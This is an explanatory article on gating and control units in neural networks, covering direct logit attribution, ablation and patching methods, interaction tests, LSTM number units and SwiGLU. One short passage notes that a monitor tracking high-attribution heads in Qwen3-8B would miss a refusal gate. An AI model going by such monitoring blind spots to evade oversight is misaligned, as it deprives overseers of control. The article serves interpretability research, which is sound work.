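# Gating and control units in neural networks: how they suppress or amplify later outputs, and how to detect them

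## What gating and control units are

A gating unit, or gate, is a part of a trained neural network whose activity changes how much other parts affect the output, or whether some later process runs at all. It may contribute almost nothing to the output directly. A control unit is any part whose change alters the network's behaviour as a whole, whether or not it acts as a gate. A unit is anything a researcher can change on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head or a learned feature. Some units raise or lower a language model's confidence, some make particular words less likely, some switch attention heads off, and some hold back or release a default answer. Researchers have found most of the known examples in transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models.

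### The parts of a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position predicts the next one. For every position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel between layers, hundreds of numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers say a component "reads" the stream when it takes the vector as input and "writes" to it when it adds something.

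Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The head then writes the weighted sum of the value vectors from those positions to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stressed that where a head reads and what it copies are separable computations. An upstream unit can therefore change where a head reads without changing what it would copy from each position.

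The feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, work on one position at a time and consist of neurons. A neuron multiplies the stream by its input weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to get its activation, $n$. The neuron then adds $n$ times its output weights to the stream. As Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, the input weights determine which inputs activate the neuron, and the output weights determine its downstream effect.

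Before a component reads the stream, layer normalisation brings the vector to a standard size:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m(x)$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is their variance, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns a multiplier $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each dimension. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Many recent models use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square. In both versions the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a large number in one dimension shrinks all the others.

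After the last layer and a final normalisation, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. In the smallest GPT-2, this step turns a stream of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. A token whose logit is 4 higher than another's is about 55 times as likely.

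### Features

Neurons are awkward units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by the texts on which it is active. A transcoder learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, which gives its features input and output weights much like a neuron's. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of their own feed-forward layer and all later ones, with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

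Features come from an approximation of the model, and the approximation can be inaccurate. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer test model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with a known circuit, a cross-layer transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links. This error is serious for gates because a gate is usually a middle step in a chain.

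### Three things called gates

Engineers use the word for a multiplication that they build into the architecture. The network computes a score between 0 and 1 from its current input and multiplies some other signal by it:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

$Y$ is the signal, $X$ is the input, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A sigmoid output of 0.1 lets a tenth of the signal through. Recurrent networks called LSTMs have had these gates since the 1990s, and the feed-forward layers of most current language models contain a similar gate. Anyone can find a built-in gate by reading the code, but the code doesn't show what the trained network uses it for.

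Interpretability researchers have also found gating that nobody designed. Softmax and normalisation both divide by a total, so a unit can reduce other components by increasing that total. For example, if an attention head's value vector at the first token is close to zero, putting more weight on that token leaves less for the others and shrinks the head's output. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons that shrink heads' outputs by increasing their attention to the first token.

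Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, make a similar argument about normalisation. In many models, a few fixed dimensions of the residual stream hold enormous values on nearly every token, but their learned multiplier $\gamma$ is tiny (0.006 in one example, against an average of about 1). The enormous values increase the divisor for every other dimension, and the small $\gamma$ then nearly removes them from the normalised vector. They seem to be necessary, since training a 2-billion-parameter model diverged when Qiu and colleagues capped them at 100. Because these values are large on almost every token, they are perhaps closer to a fixed setting than to a switch, but they rescale the other dimensions in the same way a switch would.

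In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues added a sigmoid gate to the output of each attention head and trained the models from scratch. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Without the gates, attention to the first token probably served as a makeshift way to control the strength of a head's output, which built-in gates can do directly.

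Work on refusals and on models' reports about themselves uses "gate" in another sense, for a unit whose state determines whether a later process runs. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a study of how language models come to refuse requests, defines a gate as an upstream component whose state influences whether a "downstream cascade begins". Such a gate need not contain the policy or determine the response by itself. The definition doesn't require a multiplication or a shared divisor, so the gate may simply write a vector that later heads respond to. The different senses of "gate" can overlap. For example, a neuron that sends a head's attention to the first token rescales that head, and if a longer process starts with the head, the neuron also stops that process.

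### Gate, carrier, amplifier and suppressor

An invented example shows how the roles differ. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions in the language of the question. A user asks a question in French, and the correct answer is "oui". The relevant quantity is the gap between the logits of "oui" and "yes". Four units affect this gap, and the normalisation divisor stays fixed for now.

G is an early neuron that fires on French text. Its output weights have little direct effect on either word, but they shift the query of a later attention head, C. When G is on, C attends to the French question and adds 3 to the gap; otherwise it attends to the first token and adds nothing. Two later neurons, A and S, read C's output. A adds half of C's contribution (1.5) to the gap, and S subtracts a sixth of it (0.5). Including G's small direct effect, the gap is 4.02, so "oui" gets about 98% of the probability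 that the two words share.

| Unit | Role | Direct contribution to the gap | Gap without the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | gate | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| C | carrier | +3.00 | 0.02 |
| A | amplifier | +1.50 | 2.52 |
| S | suppressor | −0.50 | 4.52 |

C is the carrier because it writes most of the signal that appears in the output. A is an amplifier because it strengthens a signal that started upstream. Without A, the model still answers "oui", but with less confidence. S is a suppressor because it lowers the score of a particular word. The term also covers units that lower another unit's activity, so a neuron that kept G from firing would be a suppressor too.

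G contributes only half a percent of the gap, but removing it eliminates the whole gap. The last column alone does not distinguish G from C, because removing either one ruins the answer. G differs from C because its removal has this effect even though its contribution is tiny, and because it depends on C. In a copy of the model without C, switching G on moves the gap by only 0.02.

### Why a small output can hide a large effect

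The table's column of direct contributions corresponds to a standard measurement, direct logit attribution. The final stream is a sum of component outputs, and the unembedding is linear, so each component appears to have its own share of every logit. For a component $c$ and a word $w$ the share is

$$f^c(x)\, W_U[:,w]$$

that is, the component's output multiplied by the word's column in the unembedding matrix. The method remains in everyday use. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives it from the linearity of the final logit, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) states that projecting any module's output through the unembedding gives a direct reading of its contribution.

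However, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) notes that layer normalisation is linear (plus a constant) only if its divisor is treated as a constant. A unit that works by changing the divisor breaks this condition. For example, we could add to the invented model a last-layer neuron, R, which writes a vector uncorrelated with the rest of the stream, in directions that the unembedding ignores. If that vector has three times the variance the stream already had, the total variance quadruples, the divisor doubles, and every logit halves (leaving aside the learned shift $\beta$). The gap falls from 4.02 to 2.01 and the probability of "oui" from 98% to 88%, even though R's direct logit attribution is zero. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons that work much like R, known as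 entropy neurons, and points out that direct logit attribution would have missed them.

Attribution misses G because it counts everything C writes as C's contribution, whatever caused C to write it. Frank reports a real case in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 1,152 attention heads. The head that Frank identifies as the gate ranked 149th by direct attribution on one set of prompts and 292nd on a larger one, with under 1% of the total. This case is less clear than the invented one. The later heads that Frank tested as amplifiers also contributed under 1% each, so a small direct contribution does not by itself mark a gate. Also, swapping the gate's activation for its value on a matched harmless prompt closed only about 1.1% of the gap between sensitive and harmless prompts on Frank's main measure. That effect is well above what chance would give, but much weaker than G's all-or-nothing effect.

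Explaining or monitoring a model by what its components write to the output can miss gating units. A monitor that tracked the hundred heads with the largest direct attribution in Qwen3-8B would not include Frank's gate. If the gate failed to fire, the monitor could detect a weaker refusal signal in the later heads but could not trace the change to the gate.

More elaborate tools miss some of the same effects. Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another and the output on a given prompt. To keep these effects linear, they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors, the two places where rescaling happens. In many cases where the interesting computation was in attention, they found their graphs "essentially useless". By default, the graphs also show only active features, so they omit a feature that another has suppressed, even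 when its inactivity explains the answer. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, which supplies some of the missing information.

### One word, several tests

Authors use "gate" for quite different findings, and a claim about a gate is only as informative as the test behind it. Frank supported the label with interventions. Swapping the gate's activation between prompts shifted the measured response, and removing the gate weakened most of the later heads that Frank tested.

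*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar and colleagues, studies whether a model can report that experimenters have added a vector to its activations. The gates it describes are transcoder features that push the answer toward "No". Macar and colleagues chose the 200 strongest candidates by direct logit attribution, the same measurement that misses Frank's gate, and then tested them by intervention. In the terms of the table above, these features are partly carriers of a default answer, since they write the "No" themselves. The study's "evidence carriers" are suppressors in the sense used here, because they reduce the gates' activity, while its "suppressors" are features whose presence strengthens a gate.

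Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) study a similar kind of report in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They copied the outputs of attention heads between runs with and without an added vector, and used an optimiser to pick the 32 heads whose replacement most changed whether the model reported anything. They ran the search once for heads that turn reports on and again for heads that turn them off, and they call both sets "gate heads".

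## How ablation and activation patching measure a unit's effect

In ablation and activation patching, researchers change a unit's activation while the model runs and measure how the output changes. The result can depend on the replacement value, the prompts and the output measure they choose. These choices matter more for a gate than for most units because a gate's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

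### What to write in

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Three kinds are common.

| Ablation | Value written in | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | What does the unit's whole output do, including any part that never varies? |
| Mean | The unit's average over a set of reference inputs | What does the unit's variation around that average do? |
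| Resample | The unit's value on another input | What happens when the unit responds to the wrong input? |

Mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) illustrate this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* with a tiny transformer that they compiled from a known program. The model computes the share of characters so far that are "x". The program uses one of its connections only for the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces these positions with identical ones, so it changes nothing, while zero ablation removes them. Whether the connection counts as part of the mechanism therefore depends on the type of ablation.

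The same problem arises with G, the neuron in the earlier example that fires on French text. If the reference prompts are all French, mean ablation leaves G on, so G appears to have no effect. If half are French, mean ablation leaves G half on, a value it may never take on a real prompt. Resampling from the mixed set always gives G a realistic value, but half the time that value is "on". A better method is to replace G's activation with its value on matched English prompts. If a gate is on for nearly every input, any average or resampled value will leave it on, so closing it requires zero ablation or another deliberately chosen "off" value.

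Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Zero is a reasonable ablation value for a neuron or feature that is usually inactive, but an attention head may never output anything close to zero. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, recommends zero ablation when no contrasting pair of prompts is available.

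The replacement value can also do damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of the unit's information about the input, from "spoofing", in which the new value gives later components false information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model's performance least. They tested this on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So in this test, most of the damage from standard ablations came from the replacement value. The method would still be a poor test of a gate that is on for most of the prompts, because the least harmful constant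 would probably leave it on.

How much it matters whether one uses zero or mean ablation seems to vary. Li and Subramani ablated whole circuits (sets of components that a search had linked to a task) in five models, and the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97. Rankings of single heads depend more on this choice. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), single ablations identified the backup heads in GPT-2 small with a score of 0.603 using zero ablation and 0.753 using mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

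### Patching in two directions

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. One run uses a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and the other uses a changed prompt (often called "corrupted"), which does not. Denoising copies from the clean run into the changed run to test whether the unit's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies from the changed run into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary, and is a form of resample ablation with a carefully chosen replacement.

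Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions of patching are not symmetric, and gates illustrate why. In the invented French model, if the changed prompt is an English translation of the question, G is off and C attends to the first token. For simplicity, we assume the gap between "oui" and "yes" is then 0.

| Patched unit | Gap after noising (4.02 before) | Gap after denoising (0 before) |
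|---|---|---|
| G, the gate | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| C, the carrier | 0.02 | 4.00 |

Noising either unit ruins the answer. Denoising G has almost no effect, because C then attends to the question, which contains no French to copy. Denoising C restores the answer almost completely, but G still matters because C's clean activation already includes G's effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an AND gate because the output needs both units. Noising reveals both, while denoising reveals only the last one in the chain. In an OR gate, either unit is enough. For example, if two units can each suppress an answer on their own, noising one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who noises units one at a time will miss both. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same mismatch mathematically, showing that patching in any one of several redundant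 carriers can flip a decision even though no single ablation can.

Noising and denoising also give different results in real models. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. One head that copies the correct name to the output had a denoising effect of +2.575 on the logit difference, the largest of any head, but a noising effect of only +0.294. Its contribution shrinks when the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt. Heads that detect the repeated name had a denoising effect near zero but a clear noising effect. In GPT-2 medium, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.15. Searching for gates by denoising alone would probably miss most of them.

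Patching results depend on how the prompt is changed, as well as on the direction of patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding random noise to the embeddings of key words with swapping those words for similar ones. On clean IOI prompts, the heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping names kept this pattern, with the two names' roles reversed. Adding noise split the attention between the names (0.26 and 0.21), so it disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words whenever possible.

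Later work supports using natural prompts but suggests that very similar ones can hide a head's effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names, noising and denoising gave nearly the same ranking, and all four induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, fell out of the top 26 heads. When they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, one of those four heads ranked second. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so these heads should behave much as they did on the original. A test of a gate should use a changed prompt that is ordinary text and puts the gate in its other state.

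Researchers often divide the patching effect by the difference in output between the clean and changed runs, so that 1 means full recovery. Some report separate fractions for installing, removing and rescuing a behaviour. Testing every unit this way requires a separate run for each, so for large searches researchers use a faster approximation called attribution patching.

### Total effect, direct effect and single routes

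Patching a unit changes everything that later components compute from it. The resulting change in the output is the unit's total effect. Its direct effect is the change that remains when the researcher holds chosen intermediate steps fixed, so a direct effect is hard to interpret without knowing which steps those were.

Stolfo and colleagues held one step fixed, the divisor of the final normalisation. They replaced the activation $n_i$ of a last-layer neuron with its mean $\bar n_i$, which changes the final stream $x$ to

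$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\, w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$$

where $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ is the neuron's output weight vector. For the total effect, they recomputed the normalisation from $x^{-i}$. For the direct effect, they kept the divisor from the original $x$. The share of the neuron's effect that passes through the divisor is then $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$, with DE the direct and TE the total effect. For the invented neuron R, which halves every logit by doubling the divisor, the direct effect is zero and the share is 1. In GPT-2 small, the two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed greatly for six entropy neurons.

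Path patching isolates a single route from one component (the sender) to another (the receiver). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this procedure:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the changed prompt, and store the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again. Copy in the sender's activation from the changed run, hold every other attention head at its clean value, and record what the receiver would now compute.
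3. Run the clean prompt once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value, and measure the output.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. But Wang and colleagues recompute the feed-forward layers and the normalisation, so their measure of direct effect includes routes through both. R's direct effect equals its total effect under that definition, but is zero under Stolfo and colleagues' definition.

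Path patching can show which component a gate acts on and through which input. In the French model, patching only the route from G to the logits changes the gap by 0.02, while patching only the route from G to C's query changes it by 4. Path patching also distinguishes mediation from amplification, which Heimersheim and Nanda say look identical in ordinary patching. In mediation, a signal reaches the output only through a later unit. In amplification, the signal reaches the output directly and the later unit strengthens it. Patching the direct route has an effect only in amplification.

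Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They duplicated each shared part of the network so that every route had its own copy of the input, and fed the changed input only to the supposedly unimportant routes. In a two-layer model, they tested the claim that an induction head's query depends only on the current token's embedding. This claim explained 48.7% of the effect, and adding the routes on which first-layer heads attend to the current token raised the figure to 72.6%.

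### Choosing the output measure

Zhang and Nanda, like Heimersheim and Nanda, favour the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus an incorrect answer's. Components add to it almost linearly, so a unit that adds 1 to the difference scores about 1 whatever the other components do. Units that raise both logits by the same amount don't affect it.

Probability is less reliable because the same change in a logit affects it differently depending on where it starts. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 27% to 73%. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can hide suppressors. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name in the IOI task, and the logit difference revealed both. By probability, one of them scored −0.022, within two standard deviations of the average head. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03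 in the changed run, so no head could have scored below −0.03. The choice of measure also changed where factual recall appeared to happen in GPT-2 XL. Measured by probability, the combined patching effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens, but by logit difference it was only 1.22 times.

The logit difference also cannot detect a unit that makes the model more likely to output any name at all. A patch that only damages the model can look like a recovery, because it shrinks a logit difference that strongly favoured the wrong name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits for this reason.

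A unit that rescales every logit can shrink the gap between answers without changing their order. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, a study of image classifiers, Kousar and Zia (2026) advise reporting accuracy, log-probability and the rank of the correct answer together. Because such rescaling leaves rank unchanged, an effect that appears in log-probability but not in rank is a change in confidence.

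Loss, the usual training objective, is the negative log-probability of the token that comes next. It is convenient on ordinary text, where there is no obvious pair of answers to compare. But it doesn't change when probability shifts only among the wrong tokens, and improvements on some tokens can cancel damage on others in the average. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this cancellation by averaging the absolute change in loss. This is necessary for measuring a confidence gate, because lowering confidence reduces loss when the model is wrong and increases it when the model is right.

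Generated text shows whether the behaviour itself changes, for example whether a model refuses. But the text changes only when an effect crosses a threshold. A unit that cuts the logit difference between two answers from 4 to 1 may leave the text unchanged, while one that moves it from 0.5 to −0.5 reverses the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda consider all-or-nothing measures suitable for confirming an account of a mechanism but not for searching for one. For gates, it seems sensible to search with the logit difference and then check the text, because a real effect on the logits can be too small for any user to notice.

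### Telling gating from subtraction

Suppose that ablating a unit G raises a word's logit from 1 to 4 on prompts where some signal A supports the word. G may weaken A, or it may subtract 3 from the word's score whether or not A is present. Ablating G cannot distinguish the two. The test is to measure A's effect with G on and again with G off, and to take the difference:

$$I = \big[Y(A_{\text{on}}, G_{\text{on}}) - Y(A_{\text{off}}, G_{\text{on}})\big] - \big[Y(A_{\text{on}}, G_{\text{off}}) - Y(A_{\text{off}}, G_{\text{off}})\big]$$

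$Y$ is the word's logit, and $I$ is called the interaction. With invented numbers:

| | G gates A | G only subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with A off, G off | 0 | 0 |
| Logit with A on, G off | 4 | 4 |
| Logit with A off, G on | 0 | −3 |
| Logit with A on, G on | 1 | 1 |
| A's effect with G off | 4 | 4 |
| A's effect with G on | 1 | 4 |
| Interaction | −3 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in the run with G on and A off. A study that omits that run provides no evidence that G is a gate. A positive interaction would mean that G strengthens A or lets it through.

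Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same four-run comparison for one unit against the rest of the model. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the changed one, and $M(\cdot)$ the unit's activation on either. The interaction is

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

This equals the noising effect minus the denoising effect, so patching in both directions measures it. In the French model it is 4.00 for G and 0 for C, which separates the gate from the carrier. A nonzero value shows that a unit depends on other components, but identifying them requires tests on pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran one such test in GPT-2 small. A head that suppresses the correct name lowered the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 after they ablated an earlier head, so the earlier head roughly doubles the suppressor's strength.

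The interaction between A and G depends on whether the output is measured in logits or probability. In the right-hand column of the table, G only subtracts, so the interaction in logits is zero. If the word competes with one alternative whose logit stays at 0, A raises the word's probability from 50% to 98% with G off, and from 5% to 73% with G on. G therefore appears to increase A's effect on probability by 20 percentage points, from 48 to 68.

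If G works by lowering A's activation, forcing A to its "on" value overrides the gate, so the researcher finds no interaction between them. Turning A on through the prompt and off by ablation is safer because G can still act on A.

A sound interaction between G and A does not prove that G is a gate, because removing G also weakens A when G supplies the information that A copies. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this kind of dependence in all 36 pairs they tested, each made up of a head that detects the repeated name and a head that uses the result. Path patching can help separate the two cases, because a unit that changes where a head attends acts on the head's query or key, while a unit that supplies content acts on its value. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, also produces interactions.

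### What an ablation report should state

Readers can interpret an ablation only if they know the site (the exact unit and the point in the network where the change enters), the token positions, the replacement value and the output measure. Miller and colleagues re-tested the published indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which had recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test, where everything outside the circuit was ablated. Other reasonable combinations of site, positions and replacement value gave scores above 100% or below 0%. If the replacement value is a mean, the report should also describe the inputs used to compute it. Kousar and Zia found an effect of 0.23 percentage points on large images, but it disappeared when they reused averages from smaller images.

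An ablation or patching experiment also needs a control, because disturbing a network almost anywhere does some harm. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same number and type. Most circuits passed this test, but ablating another task's circuit often did about as much damage as ablating the task's own, so a random control does not establish that a unit is specific to one behaviour. Kousar and Zia controlled for the size of the change instead. Ablating the most damaging single block in one of their models reduced accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. A change of the same size with its entries shuffled reduced accuracy by 1.29 points, so the damage came from disturbing a fragile location rather than from losing what the block had computed. Changing a unit that supposedly controls others should have a clearly larger effect than making changes of similar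 size to random units of the same type in the same layer.

Finally, the report should give an interval for the effect. Researchers can calculate it by repeatedly resampling the prompts and recomputing the effect, using the same prompts for the unit and its control. The report should also give the spread across prompts, since Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. For G, a sufficient report might state that replacing its activation at every token of 500 French questions with its average activation on the English translations lowered the gap between "oui" and "yes" by 4.0 logits (95% interval 3.8 to 4.2), and that the same procedure on 100 random neurons from G's layer lowered it by 0.1 on average.

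## Gates built into neurons and recurrent cells

The most detailed account of what a trained network uses its built-in gates for comes from a small recurrent network.

### How an LSTM stores information

A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and carries a set of numbers forward from each word to the next. In a simple recurrent network, new words soon overwrite what earlier ones left behind. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to preserve information for longer. Each LSTM unit has a memory cell $C$ and, in the standard version, three gates. At word $t$ it computes

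$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde C_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

Here $\tilde C_t$ is a candidate value between −1 and 1, and $h_t$ is the unit's output. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell's content reaches other units. A cell keeps 95% of its content after five words if its forget gate stays at 0.99, but only 3% if the gate stays at 0.5.

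Each gate is a sigmoid of a weighted sum, for example

$$f_t = \sigma(w_f \cdot \mathbf{x}_t + u_f \cdot \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + b_f)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the input from the layer below and $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$ holds the outputs of all units in the same layer at the previous word. Through the weights $u_f$, one unit can therefore open or close another unit's gates.

### Units that store grammatical number

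In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb must agree with "boy" and not with the nearer "cars". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an LSTM with two layers of 650 units gets this right. They set each unit to zero in turn and counted how often the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. For only two of the 1,300 units did this consistently reduce accuracy on the hardest sentences to about chance. Removing unit 988 hurt only sentences with singular subjects, and removing unit 776 hurt only those with plural subjects.

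| Start of sentence | Intact model | Without 988 | Without 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | 54.2% | small change |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | small change | 48.0% |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | small change | 78.3% |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | 82% | small change |
| the boy | 100% | small change | small change |

"Small change" means a loss of less than 10%. Accuracy on short sentences holds up because ten other units record grammatical number. These units switch to the number of each new noun, so they are reliable only when no other noun comes between subject and verb. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the short sentences.

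The gate values show how unit 988 gets the singular past "cars":

1. At "boy", the forget gate closes and clears the cell. The input gate opens, and a negative value, the unit's code for "singular", enters.
2. During "near the cars", the forget gate stays close to 1 and preserves the value. The input gate stays close to 0, which keeps the plural out.
3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The unit's output weights to singular verb forms are negative, so a negative value raises their scores.

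Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. The only departure from this scheme is that the input gate stays slightly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, whose second word carries the number.

Both number units are carriers, since they write the signal that determines the verb. To find what controls their gates, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose activity predicted how deeply nested each word was in the sentence's grammar. One of these, unit 1150, stays positive from the subject to the verb and then drops abruptly. Its weights to the number units' forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the cells keep their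 contents. When it turns negative, it pushes the gates the other way and the cells update. Its output weights don't separate singular from plural verbs. Like G in the French example, it seems to matter through its effect on a carrier.

The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the two carriers and consists mainly of weights and timing. Lakretz and colleagues found that ablating the syntax units as a group lowered accuracy significantly more than ablating random sets of the same size in four of five tests. But ablating unit 1150 alone did not have an effect comparable to ablating a number unit, perhaps because other units also drive the gates, or because zero is a poor "off" value for a unit that signals "keep" with positive values and "update" with negative ones. A more direct test would be to force unit 1150 to its negative value in the middle of "near the cars" and check whether the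 plural enters the cell.

The gate account predicts that a cell protecting one subject's number cannot store a second subject's number at the same time. In "the boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the network should therefore get the agreement right for "boys … know" but fail on "father … watches". *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in an Italian LSTM, which also had a very small set of units for number agreement. The model did worse than chance on embedded long-range agreement. Human participants made more errors there than on the outer verb but stayed above chance.

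In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) searched the same English network without assuming any grammatical role. They fed it identical words after different beginnings and measured how long each unit's activity continued to differ. Among the slow units, they called one group "controllers" because they are densely connected to each other and project strongly to the rest of the network. Another group, the "integrators", had the longest timescales. Ablating the two groups affected predictions at different positions in the sentence, which suggests they do different jobs. Strong outgoing connections are a reason to suspect control, but they don't show which units a controller opens or closes.

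### The gated neuron in current language models

Most current transformers have a gate in every feed-forward neuron, though they have no memory cell. The standard form comes from Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), which tried several activation functions in place of the sigmoid in an earlier gated layer. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that one variant, SwiGLU, became a standard component of open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, but that the theoretical reasons for its success remain poorly understood.

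An ordinary neuron computes one weighted sum of the residual stream. A SwiGLU neuron computes two, $x_{\text{gate}} = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $x_{\text{in}} = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$, and multiplies them after passing the first through a function called Swish (or SiLU):

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x_{\text{gate}}, x_{\text{in}}) = \mathrm{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

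The neuron then multiplies its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ by this number and adds the result to the stream. GEGLU, which Google's Gemma models use, replaces Swish with GELU, a function of similar shape.

Suppose $x_{\text{gate}} = 2$ and $x_{\text{in}} = -1.5$. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about −2.64 and the neuron writes a sizeable vector in the opposite direction to $w_{\text{out}}$. If $x_{\text{gate}}$ falls to −4 and $x_{\text{in}}$ stays the same, the gate is almost closed. Swish(−4) is about −0.07, so the activation is about 0.11, which is much smaller and has the opposite sign.

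Swish always has the same sign as its input, so the activation is positive when the two sums have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. When the gate's input is large and positive, Swish is close to that input, so the activation is roughly the product of the two sums and has no upper limit. When the gate's input is negative, Swish never falls below about −0.28, so the activation's size is at most about 0.28 times that of $x_{\text{in}}$. An LSTM gate can only multiply its signal by a number between 0 and 1, whereas this gate can also amplify or reverse its signal.

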